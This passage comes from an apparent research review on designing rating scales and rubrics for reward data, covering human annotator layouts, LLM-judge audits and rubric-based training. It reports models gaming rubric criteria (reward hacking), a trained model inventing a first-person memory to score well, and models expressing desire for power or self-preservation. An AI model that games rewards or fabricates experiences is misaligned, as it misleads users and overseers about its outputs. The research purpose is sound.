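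Three people labelled every tweet in each layout. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested the classifiers on 750 other tweets, with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tweets with a label that the classifier correctly identifies and the share of tweets without the label that it correctly leaves unlabelled.

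| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| B | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| E | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

People using layout D applied the hate speech label a quarter more often than people using layout A, although the tweets and definitions were the same. In layouts D and E, people also applied each label more often when its question came first. An earlier study by Beck and colleagues, which Kern's team cite, found a larger effect of order. Its annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

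The layout also affected the classifiers, most clearly for offensive language. The team measured agreement between their predictions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the classifiers from the four layouts with separate screens, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those classifiers and the one from layout A. For hate speech, layout A didn't stand out, and alpha was 0.75 to 0.84 across all the classifiers. Some of that disagreement must come from the layouts' different annotators.

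Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage in predicting labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have had one if annotators had formed a different idea of offensive language under each layout. The layouts may have changed how readily people applied a label, and how carefully they worked, more than what they understood the label to mean.

The researchers offer several explanations for the low rates in layout A. People may have ticked one label and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them think harder about the difference. The hate speech button also came first, and the researchers regret not testing the opposite order. These tweets have no true scores, so nobody can say which layout was most accurate.

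Reward data could be less sensitive to this kind of change, since a shift that affects both answers in a pair equally cancels out. But a form that asks for several dimensions on one screen is similar to layout A, and an annotator using it might mark an answer down for its most obvious fault and stop looking for others. Layouts D and E are the closest thing here to a controlled test of rating one dimension at a time. They don't show whether the method is better, partly because the annotators read the same 50 tweets twice and may have been tired by the second round.

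### A halo check with designed pairs

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke a halo effect. Eight annotators judged how similar two answers to the same prompt were, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the first day they gave one overall rating, and the next day they rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. Each annotator saw about 40 pairs, including three that the researchers had designed. The answers in these three pairs had little meaning in common, but the researchers had edited both to include headers, bullet points, emphasis, and a stock opening and closing.

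| Pairs | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs with little meaning in common | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.72 |
| Designed pair 1 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Designed pair 2 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 4.13 |
| Designed pair 3 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 3.63 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that the designed pairs have lower meaning scores than the ordinary pairs but slightly higher overall scores, which suggests that matching form raised the overall impression. The instructions for the overall rating mentioned visual presentation, so people were right to count it. It would be a halo error if the matching layout had also raised the meaning scores, but those scores were low.

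This is mildly encouraging for forms that separate dimensions, but it comes from three pairs, and nobody rated the same pairs without the edits. The overall rating always came first, so the experiment can't show whether waiting a day to rate the dimensions made those ratings more independent. The result for similarity also may not hold for quality, because people may find it easier to ignore bullet points when judging whether two answers mean the same thing than whether one is correct. Qiu and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings.

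For the 90 ordinary pairs in the study, agreement between annotators depended heavily on the question. On the same five-point scale, it was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. Form is visible at a glance, so people can agree on it without reading closely. A developer who picks the dimensions with the highest agreement may therefore end up with the most superficial ones.

### Training, guidance and tools

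The 2025 paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* traces the effect of annotator training on the behaviour of a trained agent, though not a language model. People compared short paths through a grid world, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares and collects or loses points. An algorithm then learned a reward function from their choices.

Algorithms that learn from human preferences have to assume something about how people choose. They might assume that people prefer the path that collects more points, or the path with less regret, meaning its moves fall less far short of the best moves available. These criteria can favour different paths. A path that picks up a coin and walks into a dead end may collect more points than one that heads straight for a distant prize, but it has more regret. In one study, researchers taught one group to judge by points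 and another by regret, while a control group learned neither rule. When the algorithm assumed that people minimise regret, it learned near-optimal play more often from the regret-trained group's choices than from the control group's. In a separate experiment, changing the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

The researchers had written the rules of the game, so they knew the true reward and could check what the algorithm had learned. There is no known true reward for checking ratings of model answers. A grid-world path is also much easier to judge than an essay, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

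*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of annotating real model answers. In the first, annotators saw only the conversation and two answers. In the second, they also had guidelines and a description, written by a language model, of what the task required. In the third, they could also use search engines and strong language models. Adding the resulting data improved an initial reward model by 0.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points, respectively.

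Each version used a different set of answers. Before the test, the team trained reward models on all three sets and found that their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore account for most of the 0.7-point gain from guidelines, but they are less likely to explain the further 2.1-point gain from tools. Tools would help more than guidelines if annotators often go wrong because they can't check a fact, since a description of what earns a 4 doesn't help them check a date. But some annotators may have copied the verdict of the language model they consulted, in which case part of the gain came from the model's judgment rather than theirs. The team tested only reward models and did not extend the test to a language model.

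Developers can also ask annotators to write down their reasons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, reward models trained to write the annotators' reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while similar models trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had more success with reasons from HelpSteer3. Their reward models wrote a critique of two answers and then chose one. The usual training rewards a right choice even if the critique is wrong, and in tests of existing models, often 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The team added a bonus when the critique made the same main points as the human one, which improved two small models' results on new pairs.

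The results show that a reward model can learn from written reasons. Having to justify a verdict may also make people judge more carefully, but neither project tested this by comparing annotators who had to give reasons with annotators who did not. Bansal and colleagues showed solved examples to everyone before a qualifying test, and Kern and colleagues gave everyone the same labelled tweets, so neither experiment measured the effect of these reference examples.

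### The missing experiment

A targeted search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that randomly assigns annotators to different anchor wordings, has them rate the same model answers, and trains a reward model and a language model on each set of ratings. The search didn't cover older work or the wider web, so such a study may exist.

Anchor wording can affect a language model only through the annotators' scores and then the reward model. The effect of wording on scores has not been tested directly with model answers. Workplace experiments have shown that misleading anchors can shift ratings of lecturers, and Kern and colleagues showed that layout can affect a classifier, but they did not vary the definitions. HelpSteer2-Preference varied the format but kept the same anchors. None of these studies traced a change in anchor wording alone from the scores through the reward model to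 the language model, so it is also unknown how much of an effect on scores would remain after training.

An experiment could test the earlier example of a correctness scale with "gives a source for a factual claim" beside the 5. Two groups of annotators would use that scale, and a third would use a scale whose top anchor describes the whole answer. The difference between the first two groups would show how much results vary when only the annotators change, a baseline missing from both Bansal's and Kern's experiments.

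Suppose the first anchor makes people choose the answer with a source 55% of the time instead of 50% when both answers are equally correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 independent judgements in each group, and more if each annotator contributed many. That is feasible, since Kern and colleagues collected about 9,000 for each layout. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this preference would add about 0.2 to the reward of an answer with a source. The researchers would then train a language model with each reward model, repeating the training several times to average out chance differences. They would count how often the resulting models add a source and how often the source supports the claim.

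## Experiments with language models as raters

An LLM judge can score the same answer under ten versions of a form without getting tired or remembering its earlier scores. Researchers can therefore have every judge score every item several times, which would be impractical for a human panel. The results are also directly relevant to training, because many developers now get reward data from such judges.

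### An audit of 12 judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave 2,377 student essays to 12 LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, dated August 2026, by fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Every judge scored each of these essays three times on five competencies, whose scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The other 1,400 essays were in English, and two trained raters had already scored each one. The project took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

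These are the results for five of the judges on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart on the same essays, yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who picks a judge by its correlation therefore learns nothing about how strict it is. (The human scores come from practice websites that don't say who did the marking. That makes the zero point uncertain, but not the distance between judges.)

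Trained human raters' average scores are much closer together than the judges'. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the range across the eleven judges was 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges tend to span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

Such differences would distort reward data if a developer had Llama 3.3 score one model's answers and Sonnet 4.6 score another's. Updating the judge can cause the same problem. Average scores fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, so a developer who made such an update halfway through scoring a dataset would mix two scales. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit.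 The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

### How much error survives a comparison

Unlike the field studies of managers, Sunkavalli's design separates a rater's general severity from the rater's opinion of one particular item. The variation in the Portuguese scores divides as follows:

| Source | Share | Cancels when one judge compares two essays on the same topic? |
|---|---|---|
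| Quality of the essay, as the judges agree on it | 56.7% | No |
| Judge's general severity | 16.7% | Yes |
| Judge's view of the particular essay | 14.3% | No |
| Variation between repeated calls | 7.8% | No |
| Essay topic, and severity on that topic | 4.5% | Yes |

The part that judges agree on makes up about 72% of the variation in score differences between two essays when the same judge scores both, and about 59% when different judges score them. Using one judge throughout therefore reduces error, but a fair amount remains.

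Judges can also agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same preferences. The low correlations with the human scores partly reflect noise in those scores. On the English essays, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the set, while the second trained rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77.

Repeating the call does little about this, because averaging several calls only makes the same judge's scores steadier. Nine of the 12 judges gave acceptably repeatable scores from a single call, and the rest needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

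Severity may also change with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human raters marked too harshly. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges' tendency to score towards the middle remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth. Where this tendency is real, a regression model trained on the judges' scores would learn a smaller gap between good and bad answers.

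### Rewording the rubric

Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions in Portuguese and English and checked whether the 11 judges kept the same order of strictness. In Portuguese the order barely changed, with 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapping places (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). In English, 12 pairs swapped places (tau was 0.56).

This doesn't necessarily mean the judges read English less reliably. On the first English set, nine of the 11 judges differed in severity by no more than 7% of the scale, so a small shift could reorder them. The Portuguese severities were more spread out.

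A bigger change to the form, replacing five separate scores for the Portuguese essays with a single overall score, had a bigger effect. One judge's severity moved by 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. Some judges became stricter and others more lenient, so a calibration made for one form may be wrong for another. For reward data from comparisons, though, it matters more whether a new wording changes the order of the essays, which a ranking of judges by strictness can't show.

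In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, in the role of an investor, to read descriptions of two business models and choose the one more likely to succeed. Swapping in synonyms made little difference, but rearranging the clauses of the question changed the probability of choosing one of the business models by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. The response format mattered too. Given the statement that business model A was better than B, GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" to a yes-or-no question but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale.

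Camuffo and colleagues also added a line saying that someone backed one of the options. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel moved the choice by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with naming Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. They call this a halo effect. This is a doubtful example because the question was about success, and a famous backer brings money and attention. The same shift would be harder to defend if the question had been which plan was better written. All of these tests used a single pair of texts, so they show that such shifts can happen but not how large they usually are.

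### Halo in judges

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and correlated the residuals, which are the differences between the scores a judge gave and the scores the model predicted. If a judge's grammar and argument scores tend to be higher than predicted on the same essays, something beyond the essays' estimated quality links them. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays.

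The preregistered test compared this with human raters of English essays, whose average was 0.15. The judges exceeded the human figure by slightly more than the margin set in advance. But the two groups had rated different essays on different qualities. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same qualities as the people, and the result reversed:

| English essays | Judges, median and range | Two trained raters |
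|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

There is thus no credible sign that judges show more halo than trained people, although Sunkavalli regards the question as open. The second comparison was not preregistered, and the measure is unstable. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. Similar problems led appraisal researchers to propose giving up halo indices in 1993.

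To test whether separate calls reduce halo, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Portuguese essays again, with one call for each competency. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This is the best evidence so far for collecting one dimension at a time, which with a judge requires only extra calls. But each call also has its own random variation, which by itself lowers correlations. The method also does not guarantee low correlations, since the Apertus team scored one dimension at a time and their judge's scores still correlated at 0.84 or more.

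### Calibration with reference essays

A developer can correct a judge's severity by having it score some reference examples, finding its average error and subtracting that from every later score. Sunkavalli tested this on 400 essays that had played no part in the correction:

| Reference essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Thirty essays gave nearly all the improvement that 100 did, and ten gave about three quarters of it. Correcting the spread of the scores as well as the average reduced the error to 154, but the difference was too small to be sure of. More elaborate matching of the two distributions did worse, with an error of 178, because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

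The correction matters most when a threshold decides something. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite, one of the strict judges, wrongly failed 56% of the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration on 100 essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%. Overall, its decisions disagreed with the human scores much less often, but still about a quarter of the time.

Calibration helps when a dataset mixes judges or versions of a judge, or when the developer keeps only answers above some score. It doesn't help a developer who trains on one judge's comparisons, because the judge's severity cancels out.

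Reference examples can also show where a judge is weak. Cong and colleagues had 17 small open models rate the SummEval summaries and looked for ratings far from what a Rasch model predicted. On consistency, the models' ratings were erratic for 75% of the summaries, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, they were erratic for 35%, compared with 57% for people. These models seem to need human help most when checking a summary against its article. Their steadier ratings on coherence are weaker evidence that they judge it well, because they could all be making the same mistake.

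### Points out of order

Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models ten questions about up to 5,990 social media comments. Most questions had five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or similar. The models used the scale points out of order when rating dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The steps were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, and two other questions had a single step out of place.

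Nonetheless, the models agreed with each other about violence slightly more than people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 compared with 0.70. Raters can agree well about which comments call for violence without agreeing on how "disagree" differs from "strongly disagree".

Human raters had similar trouble with these questions, so the scale's creators had already reduced violence, genocide and dehumanisation from five options to two. The questions themselves are probably the cause, since a comment either calls for killing people or it doesn't, which leaves the middle options with little to describe. The SummEval experts used the consistency scale in much the same way. Merging points is an easy fix. When Sachdeva and Boudol merged them as the creators had, the ranking of comments from the models' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking.

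Merging does not fix differences in what the words mean to each kind of rater. One comment told an immigrant, in crude terms, to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of the models said it was dehumanising. About 88% of both groups said another comment, on disabled people, called for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. The models seem to take the severe questions more literally than people do, but they apply the general label "hate speech" more freely. An anchor that works for human annotators may therefore mark a different level for a model judge.

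The order of the questions also had an effect. Putting the most severe question first made most of the nine models less likely to give high ratings. The change was clear for four of them, which were also the four least capable on a general index. For the most affected model, the odds of moving up a step fell by nearly half.

### The range of the numbers

Li and colleagues gave the same items to six judges as to their 12 students, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Again, an intraclass correlation of 1 means identical scores:

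| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with one another | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Judges' average with people's average | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Judges with the six women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Judges with the six men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Judges with people, chatbot answers only | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Judges with people, summaries only | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |

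Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale, on which judges and people agreed best overall. Its advantage over 0–100 is tiny for a test with 150 items, and 0–10 did best on chatbot answers, which are the closest match to reward data. The lower overall agreement between judges and people on 0–10 is again due in large part to the six men. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales.

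When rating moral choices and toxic statements, a judge gave nearly the same scores on all three ranges after rescaling, with average consistency of 0.96 and 0.95. For chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and the weakest judge scored 0.48. Some of this inconsistency would have appeared even on an unchanged scale, because the judges ran at a temperature that lets scores vary from call to call. Even so, developers should not pool scores from different ranges by simply rescaling them.

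### From a written principle to a trained model

Language model judges read the rubric, and a developer can train a model directly on their judgements, so the rubric's wording affects the trained model more directly than it does with human annotators. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, describes an early test. A language model read a question, two answers and a written principle, and gave the probability that each answer was the better one. The team trained a reward model on these judgements, and then trained a chat model against it.

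One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, with four principles for each. The alternative was a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The reward model trained on the specific principles was somewhat better at identifying the five traits. But crowdworkers found the chat model trained with the general principle almost as harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles about harm, and it expressed less desire for power or survival than that model did.

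Large differences in the written text made only moderate differences to the trained model. One reason may be that the judging model already had an idea of what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) stresses the drawback that the model fills in a vague principle from its training data, in ways its developers can't easily see. Kundu and colleagues likewise concluded that detailed principles give finer control over particular harms.

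### Criteria as rewards

By 2026 there was enough work on rubrics as training rewards for a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), which covers their use both where no answer can be checked automatically and as a supplement where one can. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several versions. They started from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A judge scored the answers, and training pushed the model towards those that did better than the rest of their group:

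advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This formula removes the effect of a judge's severity. Rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give the same advantages as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It also magnifies small differences, because 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 give those advantages too. If the answers in a group are otherwise equal, a slight difference in score caused by the wording of a criterion can determine which of them the model learns to imitate.

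In one comparison the judge always gave a single score from 1 to 10, but it had different material to work from. The team tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians:

| What the judge had, besides the prompt and the answer | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
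| Criteria that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Scales with undefined numbers did worst by a wide margin. The appraisal literature had suggested this result, and here the difference appears in the finished model. The criteria were specific to each prompt, such as whether a response gave the correct dose of a drug. In a separate comparison, criteria written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general ones, such as "response is concise".

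Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge rather than scale design, since the model that wrote the criteria may have known medicine that the judge did not. HealthBench also favours models trained on criteria, because it scores answers against criteria. But these models also outperformed models trained on bare scores on multiple-choice science questions, which have a correct answer, by up to 7% in relative terms.

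### Adding up the points

In another version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. One of the published rubrics is for a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic. The formula for the full dose gives 780 units, but a doctor should start with about 150. The table applies the team's weights to two invented answers:

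| Criterion, condensed | Weight | Safe dose, no working | Full dose at once, with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Steps only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
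| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrecting | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The safe answer earns 2.6 of the 5.3 points, or 0.49. The dangerous answer earns 0.38 if the judge reads the fourth criterion strictly. If the judge overlooks "then notes the lower dose", the dangerous answer earns 0.51, and the model learns to prefer it.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up points across criteria. Two answers can meet quite different criteria and get the same total, and the fixed points for each criterion don't reflect how well it separates the answers being scored. They instead use a model, related to the Rasch model, that treats the pattern of verdicts across criteria as evidence about an answer's quality.

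Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness, rather than on a single total. On HealthBench this scored higher than training on the sum at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs. They suggest that a sum varies less between answers than its parts do, which weakens the training signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training formula rescales the scores in every group of answers to the same spread. The order of the dimensions also affected the results.

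### Criteria that change style

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics, which they call "anchors", to change how a model writes. Each rubric dimension had a description, a weight and an ordered set of score levels. Training with more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 examples raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. Most of the benchmarks tested writing, emotional intelligence or instruction following.

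One rubric calls for a plain narrative style, with short sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion, under which the judge penalises anything that sounds artificial or preachy. The published samples from the trained model are in that style. Asked when it had felt most alive, the model described a moment on a mountain in the first person, though a language model has no such memory. The rubric rewards insight from "lived experience" and has no criterion for honesty, so inventing a memory was a good way to score well.

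Huang and colleagues also found that models quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, raising the reward without improving the answers. They examined answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote another rubric to penalise the tricks they found. An answer that failed this rubric lost the rest of its reward. They could then train for longer before the model came to rely on such tricks. Designers can't foresee every way a model could exploit a criterion, so they probably need to revise their rubrics like this.

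Training on criteria can change features of a model's answers that developers worry about, such as length. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on expert-written yes-or-no criteria met slightly more of them afterwards (0.795 of the total, up from 0.756), and its answers became 33% shorter. Training on human ratings like those in PRISM would have made answers longer. The evidence is thin because the test used only 81 prompts, which were also used to decide when to stop training.

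### When only the wording changes

None of these training experiments holds the criteria constant and changes only their wording. Gunjal and colleagues come closest. Their criteria carried labels such as "Essential" and "Optional", and a model trained without the labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The content of the criteria thus seems to matter more than the importance labels, but differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because an apparently similar set-up scored 37.2% in this comparison and 35.9% in another.

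Six language models also wrote the criteria without reference answers. The trained models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Those rubrics differed in both wording and content, so wording contributed at most about 3 points in this comparison.

Revising a rubric can change the scores used in training. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, human-revised rubrics gave stricter scores than machine-written ones on the same outputs. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of the human-revised version by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubric five times, scores differed between versions by 0.120. If the two measures are comparable, having the same model rewrite the rubric changed the scores about as much as human revision did. Extra strictness applied equally to a group of answers would cancel out within the group, but a change in which answers meet the criteria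 would not.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that a judge's preferences can shift in one area after its rubric changes, while its benchmark results stay stable. Developers who reword a rubric need to compare the old and new versions on the kinds of answers they will use for training, because a standard benchmark may not catch the shift.

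## A worked design for a reward-data scale

A developer who wants models to be open about their doubts could collect ratings of how well an answer conveys its own uncertainty. Ordinary preference data tend to discourage this openness. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative rewards. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

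A separate scale could counter this bias. But hedging is easy to fake, so careless anchors could do more harm than having no scale. The steps below have uneven support:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Define the dimension | Inference, and evidence from model answers on how readers take plain statements |
| Collect real answers | Appraisal evidence |
| Sort them back | Appraisal evidence; the stricter cut-off is inference |
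| Write the anchors | Appraisal evidence and evidence from model answers |
| Check them for loopholes | Evidence from model answers |
| Choose scores or comparisons | Evidence from model answers |
| Rate one dimension at a time | Evidence from LLM judges; inference for people |
| Train annotators | Appraisal evidence |
| Overlap the assignments | Evidence from exam marking and content labelling; the numbers are inference |

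### Defining the dimension

The definition for annotators is "how closely the certainty each claim conveys matches the chance that the claim is right". It excludes correctness, which has its own scale. It also excludes advice to see a professional, refusals, politeness and reminders that the writer is an AI.

Annotators can't see how likely a model is to be right about a claim, so they need a card that gives this chance for each of the answer's main claims, up to three. To estimate it, the developer runs the same prompt 20 times and counts how many of the answers make the claim. The developer then uses questions with known answers to measure how often claims with that count are right. If claims that appear in 15 of 20 answers are right 80% of the time, the card gives 80%. Where specialists disagree about the answer, a specialist has to set the chance instead.

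The card sorts chances into four bands: safe (95% or more), likely (70% to 95%), doubtful (30% to 70%) and guess (below 30%). The boundaries are arbitrary, but everyone has to use the same ones.

A plain statement counts as sounding safe. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones about as often. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An answer with no sign of doubt therefore conveys certainty, even if the model is unsure.

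### Collecting real answers

Building a BARS starts with collecting incidents, most of which are discarded. In *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994) collected 841 incidents from 93 supervisors, sent 600 on for sorting and kept 325. Fewer than 3% of those showed middling performance, so the team wrote most of the middle descriptions. In *Development of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Klieger, Kell and colleagues started with about 430 incidents for seven dimensions and also had to modify statements to fill gaps between levels.

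A developer can avoid some of this by sampling answers instead of asking people for memorable ones. For one dimension, 240 short excerpts should be enough. Two staff members give each excerpt a rough score, and the developer keeps collecting until there are 48 at each of the five levels. If 54% are kept, as in the Army project, about 26 will remain at each level. If the middle levels keep only half that share, about 13 will remain at each of them.

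The excerpts should express doubt in many ways. Zhou and colleagues found 105 hedging expressions and 76 emphatic ones in the output of models from 2023, but only 5% of answers contained any such expression when the prompt didn't ask for one, so the developer will probably have to prompt for some. The set also needs both hedges on claims that don't need them and guesses stated with certainty, or the finished scale will score all hedging as good.

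### Sorting them back

A second group, who haven't seen the staff's labels, puts each excerpt under uncertainty, correctness, clarity, safety advice or "none of these", and rates from 1 to 9 how well it does on that quality. Sadacca and colleagues had at least 16 people judge each incident, and kept the incident if at least 50% of them chose the same category and the standard deviation of their ratings was no more than 1.333. With 16 judges, that limit keeps the standard error of the average rating to a third of a point or less.

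Their 50% rule suited a choice among 12 categories but is too loose here. Suppose an excerpt fits uncertainty and correctness equally well, and each of the 16 people picks one of the two at random. There is about a 60% chance that at least 8 will choose uncertainty, so a badly ambiguous excerpt would usually pass. The chance that at least 12 will choose it is only about 4%. The cut-off for this scale is therefore 12 of 16, or 75%, with the same limit on the standard deviation. An average rating m then converts to the five-point scale as (m + 1) / 2.

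Sorting 240 excerpts takes 3,840 judgements. The Army team allowed 1 to 1.5 minutes for each judgement, which works out to 64 to 96 hours of work. The team dropped two of its 66 judges, whose choices matched the majority's only 53% and 56% of the time, against an average of 84%. Before dropping such a judge, a developer should read the judge's choices, because the judge may have noticed a real ambiguity.

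### The five anchors

Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, draw on more than 15 years of building BARS for the American military. They recommend a five-point scale with one idea per anchor and the same terms across anchors. They warn against joining two behaviours with "and", because a rater who sees only one of them can't tell whether the person has earned the score.

LLM judges have the same trouble. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required two things and the response met only one.

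| Score | Anchor on the form | Training example, kept off the form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every claim sounds as certain as it is. | "The bridge probably opened in 1932", when the chance is 80% |
| 4 | Only a minor claim sounds more or less certain than it is. | The same, with a guess at the architect's middle name stated as fact |
| 3 | A main claim sounds slightly more or less certain than it is. | "The bridge opened in 1932", when the chance is 80% |
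| 2 | A main claim sounds much more or less certain than it is. | The same sentence, when the chance is 50% |
| 1 | A main claim sounds certain when it is a guess, or like a guess when it is certain. | The same sentence, when the chance is 10% |

"Slightly" means a difference of one band on the card, and "much" means two. If several main claims fall short, the worst one determines the score. The examples stay off the form because raters can mistake an example for a rule. This is one explanation for why unrepresentative anchors pulled ratings toward them in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*.

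The card gives the chance that a claim is true, because a true-or-false verdict would reward bluffing. Suppose the card gave verdicts, so that true claims should sound certain and false ones should sound like guesses. A model that is right 80% of the time would average 4.2 if it stated every claim flatly, with 5 for each true claim and 1 for each false one. If it said "probably" each time, it would average 2.8, with 3 for each true claim and 2 for each false one. When the card gives the 80% chance instead, "probably" gets 5 and the flat statement gets 3.

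This scale should never be the only reward. A model can score 5 every time even if it guesses badly, as long as it admits that, so the developer still needs the correctness scale to reward knowing the answer more than admitting ignorance.

The worst-claim rule also penalizes longer answers. If each main claim has an 80% chance of sounding right, an answer with one main claim avoids the bottom three scores 80% of the time, but an answer with three avoids them only 51% of the time. Comparing answers with the same number of main claims avoids most of this penalty.

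### A flawed anchor and its repair

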